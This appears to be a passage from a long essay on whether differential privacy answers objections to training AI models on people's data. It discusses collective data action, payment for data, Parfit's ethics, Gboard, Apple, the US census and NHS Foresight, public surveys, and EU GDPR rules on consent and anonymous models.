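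Some of that effect occurs because a private model learns less from everybody. With the middle of three clipping limits, accuracy on the photographs fell from 86% without privacy to 61% at ε = 15 and 44% at ε = 1. Accuracy on digits fell much less, from 100% to 95% at ε = 1, and the critical mass still rose. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company cannot rely on DP to shut out a large collective without making its model uncompetitive.

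The classifiers were small, so the result may not carry over to a large language model. VaultGemma's batches of about 518,000 sequences would make the noise term much smaller, so noise might do little to hinder a collective with a fixed share of the data. Clipping would still limit each sequence's influence on training, but the collective would have more trouble controlling even 1% of 13 trillion tokens.

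Weakening collective action can be useful, because vandals who poison training data use much the same methods as workers who want fairer treatment. Privacy can help the workers too. In a simple model by Solanki and colleagues, a higher ε lets more of the collective's signal through but makes its members easier to identify. Above some value of ε, the members would prefer more privacy, even if it reduced their influence. The researchers found no specific evidence of a company using privacy to defeat collective action, though they warn that one could.

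### Leverage and payment

The limit for groups described earlier, e^(kε) for k people, also gives a minimum size for an effective protest. Suppose some change in a model has a 1% chance of happening, and a group wants to raise that to 50% by adding or withholding data. If δ = 0, e^(kε) must be at least 50, so k must be at least 3.9/ε. The group therefore needs at least 40 people if ε is 0.1, or 392 if ε is 0.01, and it might need far more.

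The opt-out comparison weakens the bargaining position of the blogger with the robots.txt file. A developer who can prove that the model would be nearly the same without her data has little reason to pay for her permission or to worry if she threatens to withdraw it.

But one person's data is cheap mainly because datasets are large, not because of DP. *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (2022) relies on the result that, in some ordinary kinds of training, a data point's contribution shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset it joins. DP's limit on that contribution can be much looser. If a model would earn an expected $1 billion without the blogger's data, a guarantee of ε = 0.01 would still allow her data to add about $10 million. DP matters more for unusual contributors, such as the only person to have recorded a dialect, because ordinary training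 might have let her data make a real difference, and she could have charged for it.

How much people receive also depends on the payment rule. Suppose two newspapers report the same fact, which is worth $100 to a developer. Once the developer has either report, the other adds nothing, so a rule that pays each paper for what it adds to the other pays them both zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could arrive:

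φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of contributors who arrived before i, and v is the value of a dataset. Each newspaper comes first half the time, so each gets $50. The payments add up to the value of the whole, which means that redundancy no longer makes everyone's work worthless.

Calculating such payments privately is difficult. According to *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026), the noise needed to hide one data point would probably overwhelm the signal of its value. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) discusses royalties as an alternative, in which contributors share a percentage of the revenue. A group could negotiate that percentage for all its members and divide the money by its own rules.

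*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a model in which compensation leaves creators better off but consumers worse off. Compensation also raises the price of creators' work, so more consumers switch to AI-generated content. The platform can accept losing a creator's sales because it keeps her training data.

### Small contributions to a large harm

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people can act wrongly by joining in something that does harm overall, even if no single contribution hurts anyone. This is relevant to DP because its defenders may feel that a use of data which makes almost no difference can't be much of a wrong. In Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim could notice the effect of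 any one press, but the victims end up in severe pain. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that none of the torturers acts wrongly.

Parfit's principle would not condemn most of the job applicants who answered the survey. It applies only to people who know that enough others will act as they do and that harm will result, and few applicants would know what the employer planned to do with β.

The employer is in a worse position, and so is a developer whose model harms a group. Parfit also describes the "Bad Old Days", when each torturer had one victim and turned that victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn was noticeable, but the same person made all of them, so he couldn't excuse himself by saying that each turn did little. A developer who trains on a million people's writing likewise makes all million uses, so it can't defend the training by pointing out how little each person's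 writing contributes.

In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, Parfit no longer appeals to what groups do together. He argues that we can judge each act by its own effects, provided we count tiny effects on very many people. This change matters when data is redundant. An extra survey answer may improve the employer's predictions very slightly and so do a little harm to thousands of people. But if the employer already knows all it needs, the answer has no effect, and on Parfit's later view there may be nothing wrong with giving it. On either view, the employer has no excuse, because its decision to use the whole survey makes a large difference.

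The same reasoning can support sharing data. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each have a pint of water that they can add to a cart for a thousand wounded men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, yet Parfit thinks everyone ought to contribute. A patient whose record slightly improves a cancer study could reason the same way. All these cases depend on whether the total effect is good or bad for people, so they support the collective objection only where the total effect is bad. They don't apply to the blogger, who objects even if the model harms nobody.

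### Controlling the pattern or its use

Many patterns are worth learning. The survey that helps an employer avoid hiring future carers could also help a city decide where to build nurseries. This weakens Kasy's comparison with carbon, because extra emissions add to the same harm whoever produces them, while extra data may help or hurt the people it describes. By making people willing to share their data, DP increases both the good and the bad uses.

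A government could therefore leave the survey alone and forbid employers to screen out likely carers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends measures that act on inference, including DP and rules against particular uses. But DP limits only inferences that depend on a person's own data, and the employer's inferences don't.

A ban on the use deals directly with the harm, and it protects applicants who never took the survey. It is harder to enforce when the employer can say it rejected people for some other reason, or when nobody foresaw the use. Uses of a language model are especially hard to foresee, because the same model can help plan nurseries and screen applicants.

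Kasy proposes that a citizens' council, chosen at random from the people in the data, make binding decisions about what an algorithm may do with that data. Members would have paid time and access to experts. In a review of Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*, the economist David Autor (2026) agrees that individual data rights cannot provide this control, because you are "close to a redundant data point for predicting yourself". Autor expects many readers to doubt that democracy is currently able to do better, and notes that Kasy does not fully address whether the argument is about AI or about corporate power in general.

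A council could address the objection of the patients' forum whose members voted no and found their discussions in a training set anyway, but it might not satisfy the blogger, whom it could outvote. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (2026), a policy brief from the Institute for Family Studies, proposes associations that people choose to join and that bargain with companies on their behalf. This leaves individuals more room to refuse, but an association can't stop outsiders from supplying data that can be used to make predictions about its members.

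The developer could also set the guarantee for groups instead of individuals. For the job seekers' survey, protecting any household of five at ε = 0.1 would require five times the noise, which would typically shift each count by about 50. The employer and the city would hardly notice a shift of that size among 40,000 suburban applicants. Protecting any group of 1,000 would require shifts of about 10,000, which would badly distort a count of 24,000.

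The noise would have to be about 400,000 to hide the suburban applicants as a group. Neither the employer nor the city could then learn anything useful about them. Solanki and colleagues mention attribute privacy, a more targeted approach that protects chosen properties of a dataset, but they say it remains difficult to build into modern training methods. Somebody would also have to choose which properties to hide, and hiding a pattern from the employer would also hide it from the people planning nurseries.

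## What deployed systems ask and what surveys find

An organization that wants data from many people has to decide how much say to give them, whether or not it uses DP. Véliz (2020), in *Data, Privacy and the Individual*, summarizes a paper by Alfred Archer and colleagues on the options. The organization can ask for volunteers, compel everyone to take part, include everyone who doesn't opt out, or pay people. Volunteers have the most control, but there may be too few of them to represent the population. Compulsion includes everyone but gives them the least control. An opt-out system falls in between, though people may not know what they are part of or may find it too complicated to leave. Archer and colleagues favour payment but worry that it tempts poorer people most.

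DP can accompany any of these. Three of the four systems below use it, and they differ in how they handle permission.

| System | Does it limit each person's influence? | Does anyone ask permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Google's phone keyboard | Yes, for everything one phone contributes to a model | Users can switch contributions off |
| Apple's usage statistics | Yes, for each day's reports | Yes |
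| 2020 US census | Yes, for each person | No, the law requires an answer |
| Foresight, an English health model | NHS England describes no such limit | No, and only one of two opt-outs applied |

### Gboard and Apple

Gboard suggests the next word as people type. To improve the suggestions, Google has participating phones calculate an update from what their owners typed and send only the update. Google clips the updates, sums them and adds noise, much as DP-SGD does with gradients. The privacy unit is everything one phone contributes during training, so it covers far more of a person's writing than VaultGemma's unit, which is a single sequence of text.

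The strength of the guarantee varies widely. In 2024 Google reported values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 Gboard models, which serve different languages and countries. Leaving δ aside, one person's typing can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7 at the lowest ε and about 880,000 at the highest. Google also pretrains these models on public web text, and the guarantee does not protect a blogger whose posts are in that text.

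Gboard users can stop contributing in the keyboard's settings, an option the blogger didn't have. But an opt-out setting is a weak way to ask for consent, because someone who has never opened that menu may be glad to contribute, may not care, or may not know that her typing is used for training.

Apple asks for permission more directly, inviting people to share analytics when they set up a device, and it collects statistics with DP only from those who accept. The device adds noise before sending any data, as in randomized response, so Apple never holds the exact answers. For popular emoji, Apple has published an ε of 4 for one report a day. That guarantee covers one user's data for a single day, so one person's worst-case privacy loss over a 30-day month adds up to 120.

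Few people who accept could say how well this protects them, and experts disagree about it. In another of the papers that Véliz summarizes, the computer scientist Paul Francis notes that Apple and the outside researchers who reverse-engineered its software disagree about how private the software is. He adds that no international standard or industry body defines what may be called differentially private.

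In 2025 Apple began using the same approach to improve its AI features. It generates artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to phones whose owners share analytics. Each phone then reports, with noise added, which artificial emails most resemble its owner's recent mail. Apple learns what typical emails are like without collecting any user's mail. The owners have agreed to share analytics, although someone who agreed years earlier may not have expected this use. The people who wrote to them have not agreed to share anything, just as Alice has not agreed when Bob's messages mention her divorce.

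### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau doesn't need anyone's consent. The law has required people to answer since the first census in 1790, when those who refused could be fined, and one adult usually answers for the whole household. The law also forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person, and the Bureau used differential privacy to meet this requirement for the 2020 census. In *Centering Policy and Practice*, Cummings and Sarathy (2024) suggest that older methods, such as swapping some households' details, may no longer meet the Bureau's obligations because attacks on them have become easier.

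The US Census Bureau added less noise than one might expect to the tables that states use to redraw electoral districts. It set ε at 17.14 for the data on people, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 28 million. The Bureau spread this privacy loss over a very large number of counts, so the real risk from any one table was probably small, but the proven limit on each person's loss is close to meaningless. It published each state's total population with no noise.

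Alabama, a user of the statistics, sued over even this much noise in 2021 because it thought DP would make the figures too inaccurate. The judges refused to block the method. Nobody could have complained that DP was a substitute for permission, because Congress had already settled the question of permission.

An AI developer can't easily use this argument. People who dislike the census can vote for representatives who would change it, and the Bureau's power to demand answers came with legal duties. A company that scrapes the web doesn't answer to voters in this way and has no such duties. The census shows that an institution can legitimately use people's data without asking each of them, but the Bureau's authority came from a legislature and would have been the same if it had added no noise.

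Cummings and Sarathy describe a debate over whether using published census totals to guess a person's race from their surname violates that person's privacy. Defenders of DP say it doesn't, for the same reason that the smoking study didn't violate Mary's. Others think it does, because it reveals something sensitive about an individual. Someone who holds the collective objection could add that respondents had no choice about contributing to the pattern.

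### NHS Foresight

Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the earlier ones. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to auto-complete. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the records of about 57 million people, which contain more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. According to ZME Science, the latest version builds on Llama 2, Meta's language model.

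NHS England, which runs the health service in England, relied on access controls. It de-identified the records and let approved researchers use them only inside a secure computing environment. The trained model stays there too, and results can leave only after staff have checked them. NHS England doesn't mention differential privacy among the safeguards. Its measures limit who can see the records and query the model, but not how much the model can learn from one patient's records.

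The de-identification was fairly light. The privacy campaign group medConfidential explains in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) that a code replaces each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number, but the rest of the record is unchanged. A woman who has given birth three times would almost certainly have a unique set of delivery dates, so anyone inside the environment who knew those dates could find her and see everything else in her record. Latanya Sweeney exploited the same weakness in the Massachusetts hospital data.

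The doctors who objected in 2025 had a different complaint. The training data included general practitioner (GP) records that NHS England had collected for research on Covid-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it hadn't known that anyone was using the records to train an AI model. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

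Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, and David Wrigley of the BMA raised concerns about Foresight without saying that it had leaked anything. Hawthorne said in an RCGP statement (2025) that patients need to trust that nobody is using their data "beyond what they've given permission for". Wrigley was more concerned with procedure. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, he said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes, and that patients shouldn't have to worry about AI models using what they tell their GP without a full range of safeguards.

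Patients had not individually agreed to the Covid research either. NHS England collected the records under emergency arrangements, so the "permission" was a limit on what the records could be used for. Gertrude's agreement to heart research had the same kind of limit, so the researchers had to ask her again before studying acid reflux.

NHS England replied that the research came under an existing agreement, which a professional advisory group of GPs had reviewed. According to a written answer from Baroness Merron, a health minister, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), the GPs' group gave advice in June 2020 and July 2021, and a second independent group reviewed the agreement eight times, the last in November 2022. Individual projects then needed approval only from the research programme's own board, which included an NHS representative. But medConfidential says Foresight began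 in 2023, after all of those reviews. The GPs' group had therefore advised on a programme about Covid and heart disease without considering this model.

England has two opt-outs for patients who object in advance, and they had different results. One tells a GP practice not to share a patient's records for purposes other than care, and medConfidential says the Covid collection left those patients out. The other is a national opt-out from the use of health data for research and planning. NHS England did not apply it because pandemic work was exempt. medConfidential accepts that the exemption was legitimate for Covid research, so whether NHS England was entitled to ignore those refusals depends on whether Foresight was Covid research.

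The evidence on that is mixed. NHS England describes the aim as predicting outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", and lists uses beyond Covid as future ones. But medConfidential points out that the launch publicity promised early warning of heart attacks and new diagnoses and barely mentioned a Covid restriction. It also says that NHS England's independent advisers looked at the programme's other pending projects in June 2025 and did not support most of them. In a later post, *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential says most of the projects needed better applications to meet even the emergency standard.

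By late 2026 Foresight was still paused. According to the researchers' August 2026 preprint, which medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment when NHS England suspended their access. medConfidential says in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the researchers have not submitted the project for approval since.

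The outcome of the ICO's inquiry is harder to establish. medConfidential says the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's word that it was Covid research. This summary needs caution because medConfidential had complained to the ICO and is scathing about everyone involved. The group also says the investigation report seems not to be public. When somebody requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it, according to its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

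DP suits medical records because each patient's record can be one unit. If the researchers had trained Foresight with an ε of 0.1 for each patient, the model would have revealed almost nothing specific to the mother of three. This would matter most if the model ever left the secure environment, and medConfidential worries that a model of many gigabytes may contain patients' data in a form that nobody can check. The model would also have been nearly the same if NHS England had honoured just one of the national opt-outs it ignored.

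Hawthorne's objection would have been just as strong with a differential privacy guarantee. NHS England would still have used records for a purpose that the GPs had not been told about, and a small ε for each patient would not show whether that purpose fell within the original limits. The guarantee might even have made the project easier to approve without going back to the GPs.

DP would also have worked against the main reason for using everyone's records. Chris Tomlinson, the lead researcher, argues in NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that a model can help patients with all conditions only if its training data includes those conditions. If 20 people in England have a disease, an ε of 0.1 per person limits their combined influence on the probability of any outcome to a factor of about 7.4. A model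 trained with that limit might learn very little about them.

Asking permission also has practical difficulties. In 2026 the health secretary directed NHS England to share GP data with approved studies whose participants have consented. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* explains that the service uses an existing collection, which excludes anyone who registered the GP opt-out. A patient who opted out years ago and now gives a study her explicit consent still can't share her GP data through it. Respecting her wishes would require a system that tracks which decision came last and what it covered.

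### What people say they want

Doctors and campaigners spoke for the patients in the Foresight dispute. For Carissa Véliz's report, she and Siân Brooke asked people directly, surveying 1,107 respondents online, mostly American and European. Respondents ranked theft of their money first among their reasons for worrying about losing privacy. They ranked the idea that privacy is "a good in itself, above and beyond the consequences it may have" second, above damage to their credit rating or reputation, misuse by governments, and discrimination.

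This is good evidence that people care about more than harm, though the same respondents care about harm a great deal. It is weaker evidence for the consent objection. A person could value privacy for its own sake and be satisfied with DP, because nobody would learn her secrets. The blogger with the robots.txt file wants a say in what companies do with her posts, which aren't secret because she published them for anyone to read.

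Brooke and Véliz also asked how much people would pay each month to have all their personal data deleted. Of those who answered, 73% said they would pay nothing because privacy is a right that nobody should have to pay for. Another 9% would pay nothing because they weren't worried, and 19% would pay something. Among Europeans, 76% gave the first answer, compared with 68% of Americans.

Calling privacy a right doesn't specify what it is a right to. It could be a right to protection from harm, just as most people think they shouldn't have to pay the police to protect them from burglars. A respondent who cared only about identity theft could therefore have been among the 73%. The result is still evidence against treating a low price as a sign of indifference, since nearly nine in ten of those who would pay nothing gave the right to privacy as their reason.

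The survey found a large gap between what people would pay to delete their data, a median of $14 a month, and what they would demand for access to it, a median of $450. An earlier American survey by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found a smaller gap, $5 against $80. The $14 must come from the minority who would pay at all, because the median for everyone would be zero. People also tend to ask more for ordinary possessions than they would pay to get them. The gaps are therefore not enough to conclude that people regard their data as already theirs.

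The typical respondent agreed that companies may use personal data to develop new products, disagreed with selling it to third parties, and strongly disagreed with using it to influence votes or charge people different prices. A language model is a new product, so on a literal reading, training one is among the most acceptable uses. But the survey predates ChatGPT, so few respondents would have read the question that way. They may have been thinking of a shop that studies its own customers' orders.

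By contrast, 90% of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey opposed training without copyright holders' consent. The results probably differ largely because this question drew attention to the missing permission, while the other survey's question named a benefit and didn't mention permission. A question about copyright holders may also make people think of a harm, artists losing income. Neither survey included a question about whether people would still object if the developer used DP.

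Broad questions can be especially misleading. In the Brooke and Véliz survey, 55% of respondents said governments should be allowed to collect data only on criminal suspects. They were more likely thinking of mass surveillance than of the census, which their answer would rule out if taken literally.

### What people make of a guarantee

In 2021, Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles also tested how people respond to DP itself, in a series of surveys with 2,424 participants. People cared about the kinds of leak that DP prevents, and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions of DP that organizations actually publish gave people haphazard expectations, which could be wrong for a particular system. For instance, the claim that DP protects people from hackers is roughly right for Apple's emoji statistics, because Apple never receives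 anyone's exact answer, but wrong for the census, because the Bureau has to store exact answers.

Most public descriptions leave out ε. In 2023, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues tested ways of explaining it with 963 participants. The most effective explanation gave the odds that someone would draw a particular conclusion about you if you took part and if you didn't. Suppose a survey publishes the number of people who answered "yes", plus random noise, and a snoop who knows everyone else's answer guesses yours from the total. With ε = 0.5 and a common type of noise, the snoop would guess "yes" about 39 times in 100 if you hadn't taken part and 61 times in 100 if you had answered "yes". With ε = 2, those figures become 18 and 82.

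People who saw information about ε were more willing to share their data than people who saw a standard description without it, and their willingness fell as the protection got weaker. This strongly supports DP as an answer to the harm-based objection, because ordinary people can understand the bound well enough to act on it, and many regard a small ε as a reason to share their data.

It is much less informative about the consent objection, because every participant was deciding whether to share, a choice the blogger never had. A participant who agrees to share her data at ε = 0.5 might still be angry if a company took it at the same ε without asking.

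People may also want protection that DP doesn't measure. Cummings and Sarathy point out that some may care more about the total risk of their secret being discovered than about the part their own data adds. They give the example of a company that shares statistics about its users' health with insurers and is considering adding DP. Its users might object to any sharing of statistics, to sharing with insurers in particular, or to statistics that could harm individuals. Adding noise would partly address the third objection but not the first two, so the company needs to find out which objection its users have before choosing a remedy.

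### From attitudes to justification

A survey could separate the objections more cleanly by varying permission and influence independently. Researchers could describe a developer who trains a model on people's posts, and tell different groups of respondents that the developer had or hadn't asked permission, and that each person's influence on the model was large or negligible. Each group would rate how wrong the training was. The ratings should depend mostly on influence if respondents object to harm, and mostly on whether the developer asked if they object to the lack of consent. To test the collective objection, the survey could add a case in which everyone's influence was negligible but the model still learned something damaging about them as a group.

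If such a survey found that most people object to not being asked, however small their influence, it would refute the claim that the consent objection is just a confused fear of leaks. It wouldn't show that the objection is right, because people can firmly and sincerely believe they are entitled to something and be mistaken. A newspaper publisher who thought nobody should quote the paper without permission would be mistaken in this way. A survey in which nearly everyone was happy not to be asked wouldn't settle the matter either, because the blogger could still be entitled to refuse.

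Attitudes can still undermine particular justifications. A developer might argue that people who post in public have tacitly agreed to training. That is partly a claim about what people accept, and answers like those Loakman and Lin collected are evidence against it, even though their sample was unrepresentative. Expectations also matter when an institution has created them. If NHS England led GPs to believe that it would use their patients' records only for Covid research, the GPs can complain that it broke an assurance, whatever the public thinks of AI. Opinion polls cannot refute a developer who argues that it never needed anyone's agreement.

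## What data protection and copyright law decide

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, and allows some uses of it without consent. For an AI model, it raises separate questions of whether the developer had a legal ground for the training and whether the finished model still contains personal data. DP mainly affects the answer to the second question, while the blogger with the robots.txt file is complaining about the first.

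The main guidance on both comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators. Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB about AI models in September 2024, and it responded that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion leaves much to the national regulators. The lawyer Nils Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" in it and 161 of "may" or "might".

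### Training without consent

The GDPR doesn't rank consent above the other legal grounds for using personal data, which include "legitimate interest". A developer who relies on legitimate interest must pass three tests. It must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way of doing so. And the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own interest.

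DP can help with the last two tests. The EDPB accepts that technical safeguards can make a use of data less intrusive, even if they don't make the model anonymous, and can tip the balance in the developer's favour. A developer could therefore cite a small ε as one reason it didn't need consent.

Refusal also carries some weight under the same tests. The EDPB lists "retaining control over one's own personal data" among the interests to be weighed against using the data, and it treats scraping against people's wishes as a risk to their rights in itself. It also considers what people could reasonably expect, and warns that a line in a privacy policy doesn't settle this. As possible safeguards, it suggests obeying robots.txt files, leaving people time to object between collecting their data and using it, and offering an unconditional opt-out.

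A developer who ignores robots.txt files could have trouble meeting the necessity test. Fan and colleagues found that leaving out the sites that had refused made almost no difference to a small model's general ability. A regulator could reasonably ask why the developer needed those sites, and DP would not answer that question. The developer might have a better answer for a medical model, where leaving them out did make a difference.

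None of this gives the blogger a veto, and an unconditional opt-out goes further than the law requires. The GDPR lets her object only on grounds "relating to [her] particular situation", and a developer can keep using her data if its reasons are compelling enough.

In July 2026 the EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) and took comments until the end of October. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the draft treats consent as probably unworkable for scraping, because developers have no relationship with the people concerned and usually can't identify them. It also rejects the argument that posting in public amounts to consent. The EDPB therefore agrees with the blogger that she never gave permission, but doesn't think the developer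 necessarily needed it.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may soon write this into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that includes a new article on AI. The member states' governments, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first opposed that article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes an April draft in which they explicitly opposed it. By 21 October 2026 they had agreed on a text that includes it.

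As KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains, the new Article 88bis would let developers cite legitimate interest as the legal ground for processing personal data to build or run an AI system. Many already do so, but its legality has been disputed. Training data could include sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A developer who found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Differential privacy could help with that last duty, at least for details that appear only once or twice.

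The text isn't law. The European Parliament has yet to settle its own position, which Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects in February 2027, and must then negotiate with the governments. The governments did reject another change that would have mattered here, the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

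Critics think the AI article would settle in advance the balance between companies' interests and people's rights. In *AI*, a statement from the privacy group noyb, its founder Max Schrems calls the article "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, including the rights of people who have never used an AI product. KIberblick reads the article as keeping the balancing test, because the article refers to the existing legitimate-interest rule, which includes that test. This reading seems to fit the wording better, though a regulator may find it harder to rule against a use that the law mentions by name. noyb is right that the safeguards the governments added, including the right to object, would have applied anyway.

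### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a lot to gain from showing that its model is anonymous. Regulators can't assume this just because a model consists of numbers. The EDPB says personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and cites several of the extraction experiments described earlier.

Its test has two parts. The chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training data must be insignificant, and so must the chance of getting such data by querying the model, even by accident. Both parts cover any means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, and both must hold for every person in the data. A regulator can expect more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's staff can use.

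DP is one of the few techniques the EDPB names as evidence of anonymity. It suits this purpose because the DP theorem covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a model's resistance to known attacks is, as the regulators point out, evidence only about those attacks. But the EDPB's opinion specifies no sufficient value of ε, and the presence or absence of any single item on its list does not settle whether a model is anonymous.

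The legal test also differs from VaultGemma's guarantee in what it protects. The GDPR protects the person the information is about, no matter who wrote it, so it covers Fernando's number on somebody else's directory page. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of text, so it might satisfy a regulator if a phone number appears in one sequence, but not if it appears in ten.

Famous people make the test even harder to pass. A useful chatbot knows where the German chancellor was born, which is personal data about someone in its training data. Read literally, the test would stop almost any general-purpose chatbot from counting as anonymous. A developer could pass it by applying DP with a small ε and treating everything written about a person as one unit, but the model would then know almost nothing about any individual. DP can more plausibly make a model anonymous when the training data is a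 table of patients and the model only has to learn what they have in common.

### Differential privacy as a legal test

Some of the researchers behind DP want the law to rely on it more directly. The GDPR mentions "singling out" as a way of identifying someone but doesn't define it. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020), by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, one of the inventors of DP, proposes a mathematical definition.

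Suppose an attacker sees an algorithm's output about a dataset and writes a description, such as "a left-handed dentist born on 3 May who owns a parrot". The attacker succeeds if exactly one person in the data fits it. An attacker can succeed by luck, even without seeing any output. In a group of 365 people, "born on 3 May" fits exactly one of them about 37% of the time. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that they would hardly ever fit someone in the data by chance.

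DP limits these attacks. Let w be the share of the population that fits the description, and n the number of people in the data. If the algorithm had run without your record, the attacker's description would have had nothing to do with you, and the chance of its fitting you would be at most w. With your record included, DP allows at most e^ε·w + δ. Adding this up over everyone in the data gives

P[the attacker singles somebody out] ≤ n(e^ε·w + δ).

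With 10,000 people, a description that fits one person in a billion, and δ = 0, the limit is about 1 in 37,000 when ε is 1 and about 3% when ε is 8. When ε is 12, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits anything.

An older technique, k-anonymity, protects less well against singling out. It blurs a table until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose the blurred table shows 20 people with the same very unusual combination of features. If an attacker adds an unrelated detail that fits one person in 20, the longer description will fit exactly one of them about 38% of the time. European guidance from 2014 had listed k-anonymity as removing the risk of singling out, and DP as only possibly removing it. Cohen and Nissim concluded that this ranking was backwards. They proposed their definition as a necessary condition for anonymization and did not claim that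 it is sufficient.

Seeman (2023), in *Framing Effects in the Operationalization of Differential Privacy Systems as Code-Driven Law*, describes the broader proposal that grew out of this work. Anonymity would be a property of how an organization processes data, and regulators would measure it by how much the result depends on any one person. Further processing could not undo it. The law would also stop trying to prevent inferences about people in general, since any useful statistic allows some. The legal idea of anonymity would then closely resemble DP.

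Seeman thinks this would improve on older methods in some ways, because organizations can explain openly how DP works. The main worry is that if the output of a DP system is legally anonymous, an organization could move some of its uses of data into such systems and stop telling people about them. Someone might agree to share her data for the purposes she was told about and never learn of the others. Seeman gives the example of a company that trains a DP model on its users' data, then uses it to predict sensitive facts about individuals from other data they have supplied. A regulator who saw only the second step could easily underestimate the risk.

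People can't refuse a use they don't know about, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants differential privacy to substitute for consent. A blogger could at least use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to collect their posts.

A recent ruling by the EU's highest court, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), partly answers the worry. An EU banking authority had collected comments from people affected by a bank's failure and passed them in coded form to a consultancy. The court rejected the authority's argument that it didn't have to tell people about the consultancy because the consultancy couldn't identify them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organization collects it, and at that point the authority knew who everyone was. By the same reasoning, the anonymity of a trained model probably wouldn't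 excuse a keyboard company from telling customers that it trains on their typing.

Scraping is different because the developer doesn't collect the data directly from people. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the regulators' draft on scraping may excuse a developer from contacting everyone individually if that would be disproportionate. The developer would still have to publish a detailed notice and let people opt out before it collects anything. But a notice on a company's website doesn't help people who have never heard of the company.

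Seeman's objection is strongest after training. Once a model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer gives the people in the training data a say in how it is used. But the GDPR still protects anyone the model is used on. In the job seekers' example, the employer would be processing an applicant's personal data when it scored her application, even if the pattern it had learned from the survey was anonymous. So the GDPR gives her some protection at a point where DP gives her none.

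Someone would also have to decide which ε is small enough. Seeman expects few regulators to have the staff to work this out for each system, or to check that the software does what its owner claims. Companies would then largely judge themselves, and might treat any use of DP as sufficient. That standard would allow weak guarantees, such as the ε of 4 a day for Apple's emoji statistics.

European regulators haven't adopted the DP researchers' proposal to drop inference as a criterion for anonymity. Under their draft anonymization guidelines, published for comment in July 2026, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer things about the person. Data that fails any of these three criteria needs further analysis. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft gives no guidance on when to use DP. Seeman would also keep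 some legal limits on inference, and recommends requiring organizations that use DP to tell people so and to explain that it reduces harm without eliminating it.

### When the training was unlawful

Suppose a regulator finds that a developer had no legal ground for training on the blogger's posts. What happens to the model?

If a developer broke data protection law when training a model that still contains personal data, continuing to use the model may also be unlawful, and another company that acquires it is supposed to check how the developer trained it. Regulators can impose fines or order the developer to delete some or all of the dataset, or even the model. Any order must be proportionate, and the EDPB lets regulators consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data and the cost of correcting the breach.

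If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, so the EDPB concludes that the unlawful training "should not" affect its later use. A developer who can prove that its model is anonymous may therefore be able to keep benefiting from data it had no right to use.

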